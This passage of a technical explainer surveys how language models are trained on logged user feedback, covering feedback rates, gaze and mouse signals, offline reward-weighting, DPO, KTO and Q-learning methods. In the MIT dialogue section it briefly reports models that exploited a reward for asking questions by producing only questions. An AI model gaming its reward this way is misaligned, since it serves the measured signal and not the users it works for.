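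Ratings can be more reliable when researchers collect them carefully. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence summarise another 2018 translation study, which compared five-point ratings with choices between two translations. After the researchers filtered out inconsistent raters or disputed items, agreement among raters was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This contradicts the common assumption that comparisons are easier. Choosing can be hard when two translations differ by only a few words, and a developer can adjust the scores of a rater who is always harsh. A few hundred of these ratings were enough to train a reward model that significantly improved translation.

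### How many chatbot users rate answers

Papers on chatbots often state that 1–3% of users rate answers, but this range is best treated as a vendor's rough estimate. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) for the figure. *DRIFT* cites a May 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect chatbot feedback. The announcement of a Nebuly talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025), gives "less than 1%" instead.

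Measured feedback rates depend on what the researchers counted. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people used Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. None of these figures is a percentage of users, so they can't confirm or refute the 1–3% claim.

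Users who rate outputs may not be typical of all users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of ratings of Anthropic's Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73% in November, but warns that the raters are a self-selected group. *Working with AI* (2025) raises the same problem for ratings of Microsoft's Copilot, since people who use it for some tasks may be more critical than people who use it for others. It supplements the ratings by asking a language model whether each conversation completed the user's task, but that measure relies on the model's judgment.

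Heart reactions are also ambiguous. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and labelled every message without one as zero. Most of those zeros probably came from people who hardly ever react. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

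Among new users, those whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This association doesn't establish that better answers brought them back, because people who already liked the product might both react more and return more.

### What a follow-up message means

Users who are unhappy with an answer often say so in their next message. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled based on what users wrote. GPT-4 labelled 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied, almost the reverse of the balance in Claude's thumbs ratings. The products and users differ, but the reversal is plausible because dissatisfied users have to explain the problem to get a better answer, and satisfied users have little reason to write more. The labels also depend on users who click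 the thumbs buttons, because GPT-4 learned its criteria from conversations that users had rated that way.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled every user message after the first. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini was right 55% of the time when sorting the same messages into positive, negative and no feedback, so a large log labelled this way would contain many wrong labels.

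Even careful readers need a rule for ambiguous feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative. *WildReward* (2026), which extracted about 186,000 labelled examples from similar conversations, counts some relevant follow-up questions as positive because they suggest interest. If the café owner receives reply B and asks how much savings would be enough, the question could mean that B left something out or that it made the owner think. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

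Training on user complaints has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use the complaints to rewrite the answers that prompted them, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 when trained on the rewrites. It scored 51.7 when trained on answers GPT-4o-mini gave to the same prompts without seeing the complaints, and 56.2 when trained on its answers to a random sample of prompts. On MT-Bench, which has shorter questions, training on the rewrites gave the best results. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which can make its answers worse when a request is already clear.

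Wang and colleagues instead keep the answer the user disliked as the bad example, have the current model write a new answer with the complaint in view, and train it to prefer the new one. They assume the new answer is better, since nobody scores it. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The win rate adjusted for length rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably account for much of the unadjusted gain. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks.

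### Mouse movements and gaze

Users also leave evidence while they read. In a June 2026 study, Chang and colleagues recorded mouse positions and webcam estimates of gaze about ten times a second. The dataset contains 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers, who asked chatbots about topics they chose. For 695 of the questions, the workers saw answers from two models side by side and picked one.

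People tended to read further into the answers they preferred and to spend longer on them. A reward model that used only the text predicted their choices 55% of the time, and one that also used mouse and gaze measurements predicted them 64% of the time. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data were most useful for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

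The 64% is probably somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement included. Reading time is also an indirect sign of quality, since a reader can spend as long on a confusing paragraph as on a good one.

The researchers next trained eight small language models to favour the answers that each reward model predicted people would choose. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by 0.11, but this used a different method because those choices came without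 a measure of confidence.

Human raters evaluated only one of the eight models, on 30 prompts. Compared with the model before this training, they scored the text-only version 0.41 points lower and the version with mouse and gaze data 0.38 points higher. The raters' scores correlated only weakly with one another, and they did not rate the mouse-only version, which had done best.

Chang and colleagues warn that companies might collect such data without users' consent. Their reward model also can score an answer only after somebody has read it, so it can label logged answers but can't replace a judge for new ones.

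## Learning from single logged answers

Most offline methods for language models treat a whole answer as one choice and make it more or less likely. The simplest of these methods uses feedback only to choose which answers to imitate. Others also use the size of the reward, the probability the logging policy gave the answer, or evidence that the answer was bad. This extra information can produce a better policy but can also make training less stable.

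In the café examples below, each logged reply has a reward equal to its true quality, and reply D does not appear in the log. This gap is realistic, since about 37% of logs with a thousand entries would lack D by chance.

### Imitating the good answers

A developer can discard every answer whose reward falls below a threshold and train the model to imitate the rest. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for each remaining entry is

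loss = −log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. One update therefore makes each recorded token slightly more likely to follow the tokens before it.

A threshold of 0.6 keeps only reply B, so a perfect imitator always gives B and reaches an average quality of 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 also keeps A, which lowers the average to 0.57, barely above the log's 0.55. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold the developer chooses. A single threshold for all prompts also tends to keep mediocre answers to easy questions and discard the best available answers to hard ones.

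### Weighting each answer by its reward

Reward weighting keeps every answer and multiplies its loss by its reward:

loss = −*r*(*x*, *y*) log π(*y* | *x*)

Each update moves the policy in the same direction as imitation would, by an amount proportional to the reward. An update on reply C still raises C's probability, but by less than an update on B raises B's. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising one reply's probability takes probability from the others. Training converges when each reply's probability is proportional to its frequency in the log times its reward. For the café question, B rises from 30% to 38%, C falls from 10% to 7%, and average quality rises only to 0.57.

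The outcome also depends on where the reward scale starts. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward leaves the ranking of the replies unchanged, but it reduces C's weight to zero and raises B's share to 60%.

Mukherjee and colleagues justify reward weighting with the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*, where *u* is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If rewards are never negative, the inequality gives a lower bound on the new policy's average reward. The bound is exact when the two policies are identical, so any policy that beats the logging policy on the weighted objective also has a higher average reward. As the policies move apart, the bound becomes loose and is of little use for estimating the size of the improvement.

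A June 2025 study tested two versions of the method on simulated conversations. ReFit uses the rewards as they are. SWiFt standardises them by subtracting the average reward for the same task and dividing by the standard deviation, so an answer with a below-average reward gets a negative weight. The tasks came from six datasets, including science questions, database queries and mathematics tutoring. In each conversation, a simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve a problem, encouraged it to think harder, and asked for a final answer. GPT-4o scored the whole conversation, and that score was the training reward for every turn.

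They compared ReFit and SWiFt with the starting model, two methods that imitate the highest-scoring conversations, and two versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The results below come from one science dataset (ARC) and the database-query dataset (CoSQL), with the model writing out its reasoning:

| Method | ARC accuracy | ARC score from GPT-4o | CoSQL accuracy | CoSQL score from GPT-4o |
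|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38% | 6.5 | 20% | 5.7 |
| Imitating the best conversations | 70% | 6.7 | 62% | 5.3 |
| DPO on final answers | 65% | 5.7 | 52% | 4.3 |
| ReFit | 79% | 7.1 | 65% | 4.9 |
| SWiFt | 80% | 7.2 | 65% | 4.9 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve experiments, which covered each dataset with and without written reasoning. The standard errors on accuracy are mostly two to four points, so many of the differences between SWiFt and ReFit could be noise. Imitating the best conversations was also a strong competitor, and it beat SWiFt on ARC without written reasoning, 80% to 78%.

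Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their gains to using the full reward instead of a threshold. The CoSQL results fit that explanation poorly, because accuracy more than tripled while the score training was supposed to raise fell. The same thing happened on two other datasets with written reasoning. On ARC, GPT-4o gave the starting model 7.3 out of 10 for choosing correct answers, although the model's measured accuracy was 38%. One likely reason is that the starting model often failed to state its final answer in the form the accuracy check expected, and training fixed this. A program can check the answers in all six datasets, so the experiment is better evidence about the algorithm than about tasks that are hard to judge.

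### The exponential target

Reward weighting improves the café policy only slightly because B's reward is less than twice C's. A developer can make training respond more strongly by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. The exponential comes from the KL-penalised reward that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give as the usual training objective. If the logging policy π0 is also the reference policy, then for a single prompt the objective is

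Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π0(*y*)]

Define a candidate solution as

π\*(*y*) = π0(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [π\*(*y*) / π0(*y*)] + β log *Z*

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the π0 terms and leaves

β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The objective therefore has its maximum at π\*, often written π\*(*y*) ∝ π0(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

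At β = 0.05, the unnormalised weight of A is 0.6 × exp(10), or about 13,000. For B it is 0.3 × exp(14), about 361,000, and for C it is 0.099 × exp(8), about 300. Dividing by the total gives the last row of this table:

| Training rule | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the whole log | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Imitate replies with reward 0.5 or more | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.57 |
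| Weight by reward | 55% | 38% | 7% | 0.57 |
| Weight by reward minus 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.62 |
| Exponential target, β = 0.05 | 3.5% | 96.4% | 0.1% | 0.69 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the log. At β = 1, B's share is only 35% and the average is 0.56.

The simplest way to train towards this target offline is to multiply each logged answer's imitation loss by exp(*r*/β). An update on B then has about 55 times the weight of an update on A and 400 times the weight of one on C. This makes full use of good rewards, but a few highly rewarded entries can dominate training.

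The target gives D a probability of zero because D is missing from the log, but a neural network trained on the same log may still give D some probability. The network uses the same weights to compute the probability of every answer, so an update that raises B's probability also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody recorded. The log contains no evidence about whether those changes are improvements.

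### Correcting for the logging policy

B makes up 30% of the café log no matter how often the new policy would give it. *Importance weights* correct for this by multiplying each logged reward by π(*y* | *x*)/π0(*y* | *x*), the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If the new policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, each A entry gets a weight of 1/6 and each B entry a weight of 3. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1/6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.68, which equals the new policy's average quality.

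For training, the loss on one entry is

loss = −[π(*y* | *x*) / π0(*y* | *x*)] *r*(*x*, *y*)

One update equals a reward-weighted update multiplied by the importance weight. At the start the two policies are identical, so every weight is one and the methods agree. As B becomes more likely, its entries get larger weights, so training continues towards always giving B instead of stopping at 38%.

Importance weights are unreliable when the new policy often gives answers that are rare in the log. Suppose D appears once in a thousand entries, and a new policy gives B half the time and D the other half. The D entry then has a weight of 500. The estimated average reward is 0.40, which is correct, but a mistakenly recorded reward of 1 for that entry would raise it to 0.85.

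Long answers have a similar problem. If a new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer's importance weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Developers therefore often restrict, or "clip", the weights to a narrow range around one. Clipping makes training steadier but removes much of the correction.

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-LoL, an early offline method for language models that uses both clipping and importance weights. The method first trains a reference model to imitate the logged answers, and uses its probabilities in place of the unknown logging policy's. It then trains a small additional network to predict the reward that the reference model would earn on each prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus this prediction. A-LoL discards answers with a negative advantage, so the reward an answer needs to be kept varies by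 prompt. It multiplies the imitation loss of each remaining answer by the answer's advantage and clipped importance weight. For the café question, the expected reward is 0.55, so A-LoL would keep only B.

The main A-LoL experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 143,000 conversations with an assistant. For each conversation, people had marked the better of two replies. A-LoL used only the better replies and discarded about a third of those. A separate reward model scored A-LoL's replies 57.3 on average, compared with 51.9 for plain imitation and 58.6 for DPO. DPO's replies were about 60% longer, and people judged them more helpful than the dataset's own replies 48% of the time, compared with 54% for A-LoL's. DPO did better on safety, but each method had fewer than 50 safety comparisons. Setting every importance weight to one lowered A-LoL's score only from 57.3 to 56.4, so most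 of its advantage over imitation came from selecting and weighting the answers.

Baheti and colleagues also trained small models on Reddit replies that users had voted down. A-LoL discarded 48% of these replies. Its best versions scored a total of 3.18 on five automatic measures of qualities such as fluency and safety, while the best version trained on replies with many upvotes scored 3.28. Those five measures were also the training reward, so the similar totals don't show that readers would like both sets of replies equally.

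### Pushing down bad answers

A-LoL throws away the answers that did worse than expected. A developer can instead use them as examples of what to avoid:

loss = −(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *V*) log π(*y* | *x*)

where *V* is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. As in GRPO, one update makes above-baseline answers more likely and the rest less likely. With the café log's average as the baseline, B gets a weight of about 0.15, A gets −0.05 and C gets −0.15.

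Two 2026 studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt tried this on computer programs, which are easy to judge because tests can check them. Both used CodeNet, a public collection of programs submitted to coding problems, with a record of what happened when each one ran. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing all its tests, −0.1 for failing a test, −0.5 for exceeding the time limit and −1 for failing to compile. Training compared groups of four programs for the same problem, at least one of them correct. If a group contained one program of each kind, standardising their rewards would give weights of about 1.56, 0.07, −0.48 and −1.15. The program that failed its tests would get a slightly positive weight because the other two failures were worse.

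Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared this method with plain imitation. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing programs, on problems at three levels. These are the percentages it solved on its first attempt:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
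|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Positive and negative weights | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% |

Negative examples seem to have helped on the hardest problems. With ten attempts at each competition problem, the model solved 8.2% before training, 6.3% after imitation, and 11.5% after training with negative examples. Imitation was better on the introductory problems. Neither method raised the model's score on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, above its original 64%.

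A 0.5-billion-parameter version solved only 0.07% of introductory problems when trained with the standardised weights. It solved 1.67% when Wu and colleagues replaced each weight with its exponential, and 1.94% when they trained it by imitation. They suggest that small models need rewards on a different scale. The exponential also makes every weight positive, so it may have helped because training no longer penalised any program.

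The second study, *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026), followed six models through ten passes over 8,321 programs. It found larger gains, and nearly all of them later disappeared:

| Model | MBPP before training | Best result | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 57% |
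| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Some of the gains are probably smaller than they look. Anand and colleagues measured 0% on MBPP for the smallest Qwen model before training, but Wu and colleagues measured 36% for an untrained Qwen model of the same size. In the examples Anand and colleagues print, the untrained model repeats the problem and then produces unrelated words. Much of the rise from 0% to 48% may therefore come from learning to respond with a program at all. Anand and colleagues also chose each model's best result by its scores on the benchmark, which tends to overstate the gain.

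The collapse is harder to dismiss because the training data stayed the same while Qwen 7B went from its best performance after one pass to solving no problems at the end. Lower learning rates (smaller steps per update) avoided the collapse in many runs, but those runs often improved the model little or not at all.

### Why negative examples can destabilise training

When training imitates an answer, the updates weaken as the answer's probability approaches one. A simple negative weight, by contrast, keeps lowering an answer's probability long after the policy has effectively stopped giving it, because the loss improves by the same amount each time the probability falls by the same factor. For example, reducing the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million improves the loss as much as reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

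In online training, once the policy stops giving an answer, that answer no longer appears among the samples, so training stops pushing its probability down. In an offline log, C appears as often on the tenth pass as on the first, so training can keep lowering C's probability.

Lowering the probability of C also raises the probability of other answers. If the log contains enough good answers, most of the probability may go to them, but some can go to answers nobody recorded, including nonsense. An online policy would soon produce the nonsense and receive a low reward for it, but offline training can't correct the mistake because the log has no entry for that answer.

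Anand and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. At each point in a logged program, they compared the model's score for the recorded token with the score of its highest-scoring token. The two were nearly equal at first, which means the human-written programs were close to what the models would have written. The gap then widened for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for the incorrect ones. The variance of the recorded tokens' log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 in the runs with the lowest learning rates but exceeded 3,000 in some runs that collapsed. They conclude that the growing gap on incorrect programs is a main factor in the collapse, but they didn't run the same training without incorrect programs, so the evidence is correlational.

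They recommend watching these measurements and stopping early. Fresh data may also help. When they continued training the smallest Qwen model from its best point with different submissions to the same problems, its MBPP score rose from 42% to 46%.

A developer can also reduce the weight of bad answers by lowering the baseline *V*. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) prove that their method improves the policy if the baseline is no higher than the average reward, and find that training on old samples works better when it emphasises good answers over bad ones. With a baseline of 0.45 for the café question, A and B would both get positive weights and C would get a weight of only −0.05.

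### Pairs and single verdicts

DPO, introduced in 2023, uses bad answers in a more controlled way. It needs pairs in which somebody preferred one answer, *y*₊, to another, *y*₋, and it assumes that the probability of this preference depends on the difference between their rewards. The rearranged formula for the exponential target expresses each reward through the policy's own probabilities. Since log *Z* is the same for both answers, it cancels out of the difference. Training can then fit the preferences without a separate reward model:

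loss = −log σ(β log [π(*y*₊)/π_ref(*y*₊)] − β log [π(*y*₋)/π_ref(*y*₋)])

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The updates get weaker as the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin, until the pair has little further effect.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, if B was preferred to C, and B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while C's falls from 0.099 to 0.01, the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.60. About 19 percentage points of probability have gone to other answers, which might be better or worse than B. DPO has no judge to exploit during training, but it can still over-optimise the preferences in its data.

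Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses, needs no pairs, only one answer and a verdict on it. Let *s* be log [π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)], which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. In its simplest form, KTO uses

loss after approval = 1 − σ(β(*s* − *z*))

loss after disapproval = 1 − σ(β(*z* − *s*))

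where *z* is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. A thumbs-up on B makes B more likely, and a thumbs-down on C makes C less likely, even if the two verdicts come from different people on different days. Once C has become much less likely than it was under the reference policy, further updates on it fade away. A developer can also give approvals and disapprovals different weights, which is useful when one is much more common than the other.

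If each answer has a numerical reward, the exponential target provides another loss. The method of Richemond and colleagues trains the policy and a predicted value *V* for each prompt together to reduce

loss = ½ (*r* − *V* − β log [π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)])²

An update raises the answer's probability if its reward is higher than the current policy and *V* imply, and lowers it if the reward is lower. Because the loss is a squared error, each answer has a probability at which updates stop changing it. If training lowers C's probability too far, the next update on C raises it.

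### Learning from written feedback

A comment such as "correct, but too long" contains more information than a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, place the comment before the prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it:

loss = −log π(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where *c* is the comment. One update makes the recorded answer more likely when the model sees that comment. Bad answers stay in the training data as examples of what earns a bad comment, and training never pushes their probability down directly. When someone uses the finished model, it receives a favourable comment together with the prompt and writes the kind of answer that tends to earn one.

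By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model asked for an answer that receives a particular comment gives each answer with probability proportional to the logging policy's probability of that answer times the probability that the answer receives the comment. This is the exponential target with β = 1 and the logarithm of the comment's probability as the reward. If the proportion of people who call each café reply "helpful" equals its true quality, asking for a "helpful" reply gives B 38% of the time, the same as reward weighting. A more selective comment works better. If 20% of the people who receive B write that it stopped them making a mistake, compared with 1% of those who receive A and nobody who receives C, asking for that comment gives B 91% of the time.

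Luo and colleagues tested this mainly on mathematics, using a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write the feedback. Offline training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% reached by imitating only the correct answers. Most of the improvement came from a second, online stage, in which the model wrote new answers and received new comments, raising its accuracy to 38.7%. GRPO, an online method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same feedback model.

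The model learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, it solved 69% of problems when given a fully positive comment and 17% when given a fully negative one. Comments that praised brevity were a problem in the online stage because they made answers keep getting shorter. When GPT-5-nano wrote vague comments like an ordinary user's instead of comments like a professional reviewer's, final accuracy was 2.5 points lower in a comparable run.

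Luo and colleagues say the method needs no verifier or data filtering, but they built the offline log by choosing one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and they used numerical scores to pick out the positive comments. In a field without correct answers, a developer would need another way to choose the answers and identify the positive comments.

### Learning from a reference answer

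Some logs contain a good answer, such as an expert's proof or a doctor's reply, but no feedback. Plain imitation can use these answers, but it doesn't teach the model to work out an answer for itself. JEPO, from Tang and colleagues, and VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), have the model write out its reasoning. They then measure how likely the model is to give the reference answer after that reasoning, so they don't need a judge to score the reasoning.

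VeriFree's objective is the average of π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*), the probability of the reference answer *y*\* given reasoning *z* sampled from the current policy. JEPO's objective is the average of the logarithm of that probability, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the reference answer's overall probability. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the average probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. Tang and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm, which brings the bound closer to the true value and generally improved results.

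In both methods, an update has two parts. The first makes a sample's reasoning more likely if the reference answer is more probable after it than after the other samples. The second makes the reference answer more likely after the sampled reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the second part by the reference answer's current probability, so this part has little effect when the reasoning is bad. JEPO always gives it full weight. Zhou and colleagues object that if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, JEPO still trains the model to follow that reasoning with "six".

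VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate model that checked answers. But Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, which would leave VeriFree with almost no reward to learn from. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.5, for example, the whole answer's probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. JEPO's logarithms remain usable at that length, and Tang and colleagues used it to train on full mathematical proofs. It did better there than supervised fine-tuning, but they measured the probability the model assigned to reference proofs in a test set, which doesn't show that it could write correct proofs.

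On mathematics with checkable answers, Tang and colleagues report that JEPO is as effective as training with a correctness check, whereas Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently does worse. The difference may be because Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier version of the JEPO paper, which had a different title.

Neither method is fully offline, because the current policy generates new reasoning throughout training, with eight samples per question in VeriFree, even though the reference answers stay fixed. Luo and colleagues' second stage samples complete answers and needs new feedback on them. Filtering, reward weighting, importance weighting, DPO and KTO can all train on a finished log without generating new text.

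A reference answer is also only one way of answering well. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that accepting several equivalent forms of the correct answer helped slightly. The café question has many good replies that share almost no sentences with reply B, and a short story has even more alternatives. If reasoning leads the model towards one of those alternatives, the reference text becomes less likely, and both methods treat the reasoning as a failure.

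## Learning from whole logged conversations

The methods in the previous section treat each answer as a single choice with its own reward. In a conversation, the model makes a new choice at every turn (each message it writes), but the log may record only the outcome of the whole conversation. Training has to change individual turns, so a developer needs a way to divide credit for the outcome among them.

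### Dividing the credit

Suppose the model's three turns in the café conversation are a question about savings, a false claim that most cafés make a profit within a month, and a suggestion to try a market stall. The person tries the stall, enjoys it and later opens a successful café, so the logged outcome is 1. Mukherjee and colleagues used the conversation's outcome as the reward for every turn. Here, training that way would make the false claim more likely, along with the two good turns.

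Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this "misguided reinforcement" in *C3*, a study of tool-using agents trained online. Their method identifies passages of undesirable behaviour and reduces any positive credit those passages received. Adding the same information to the rewards did not consistently help.

A large log helps somewhat, because the false claim will also appear in conversations that end badly. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so a developer can't look up how the same exchange went with a different third turn. Online training could try several replies at each point, but *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, points out that the number of conversations then grows exponentially with their length. Four replies at each of five turns would produce 1,024 conversations.

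### Values and the Bellman update

The classic solution is to estimate a *value function*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the model can expect from this point on if it gives reply *a* after conversation *s* and then follows its policy. The *Bellman update* learns these values by working backwards from the end:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the conversation after the person responds, and the maximum is over the model's possible next replies *a*′. The number γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the café question, γ is 1 and the only reward is a score at the end.

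Suppose 90% of the logged conversations that open with a question continue with a lecture on tax and score 0.3. The other 10% continue with the market stall suggestion and score 0.9. Conversations that open with general advice always score 0.5. The average score after opening with a question is 0.36, so a method that averages outcomes would open with advice. The Bellman update gives the question a value of 0.9, because the model can follow it with the stall suggestion every time. Snell and colleagues call methods that average outcomes "single-step" and methods that repeat the Bellman update "multi-step". Multi-step methods can also combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another, if the network treats the two conversations as similar.

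### How unlogged replies inflate the values

The maximum in the Bellman update includes replies that aren't in the log. A neural network produces values for those replies too, but those values can't be checked against the log.

Suppose a three-turn conversation is scored from 0 to 1 and the best possible score is 0.7. At each turn, the network also values ten unlogged replies. On average it gives them the same value as the best logged reply, but with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.13. The largest of ten such errors is about 0.2 on average, and each update passes it back to the turn before:

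| Turn | Value of the best logged reply | Highest value of an unlogged reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The network's errors average zero, but taking the maximum at each turn keeps selecting the largest overestimate, so by the first turn the values exceed the highest possible score. The trained policy then prefers the unlogged reply with a value of 1.3, even though that reply could be as bad as a digression on the history of coffee. The log contains no entry that could correct this mistake, just as it contains none that could correct the nonsense that negative examples can encourage.

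More choices make the inflation worse. A model that writes one token at a time may choose from 20,000 tokens at each step, and the largest of 20,000 such errors would be about 0.5.

### The MIT dialogue experiment

Natasha Jaques, Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google tried to control this inflation in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and model replies. They based rewards for each exchange on signs such as laughter or positive sentiment in the person's response, instead of waiting for a final outcome.

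They computed 30 candidate rewards, compared them with the users' upvotes and downvotes, and trained only on those that were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length was not one of these, although earlier researchers had treated it as a sign of engagement.

They made three changes to ordinary Q-learning, the method that learns values by Bellman updates:

- A KL penalty discouraged the policy from choosing tokens that a pre-trained language model considered unlikely.
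- The value network ran several times with different parts randomly switched off, and training used the lowest result. The results vary most where there is little data, so this is a form of pessimism, the rule of assigning low value to answers about which the log gives little evidence.
- One version also replaced the maximum with a smoother average that gives more weight to higher values.

Eighty paid online workers then tested the models. They chatted for at least six turns with each model they rated, and scored its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. Ordinary offline Q-learning received a total of 8.7 out of 35. It had learned to exploit a reward for asking questions by producing only questions, such as "where did you say to me?". Taking the lowest value estimate raised the total only to 9.4, within the margin of error, while the best version with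 the KL penalty reached 12.2.

However, the dialogue model they started from scored 16.0 without any reinforcement learning. The models with the KL penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from new users than the starting model did, as intended, but the training made the conversations worse overall. These models also repeated themselves more, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small log. In a second test, they trained separate models on single rewards. A reward for avoiding repetition gave the highest total, 15.5, and training directly on users' votes gave 14.5. They suggest that people voted too rarely for the votes to be a good training signal.

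Researchers have since returned to rewarding a turn by the reaction that follows it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines such a reward with a verified final result. *EIBench* (2026) uses changes in a simulated user's emotional state, because a single final score doesn't show which turn helped. Both generate new conversations during training, so they can measure reactions to the current policy's replies.

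### Implicit Language Q-Learning

In 2022, Snell and colleagues adapted an existing offline algorithm to language models. Their method, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), avoids using unlogged replies when updating values. It trains a second value, *V*(*s*), to estimate how well the conversation can go from point *s* if the model chooses well among the kinds of replies in the log. The Bellman update then uses *V*(*s*′) in place of the maximum.

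To learn *V*, training reduces the squared difference between *V* and the values of the logged replies. It gives weight τ to replies whose values are higher than *V* and weight 1 − τ to those whose values are lower. Take the point after the café model has opened with a question, where 10% of logged replies lead to 0.9 and 90% lead to 0.3:

- At τ = 0.5, *V* is the ordinary average, 0.36.
- At τ = 0.9, *V* is 0.60, so the question already looks better than opening with advice.
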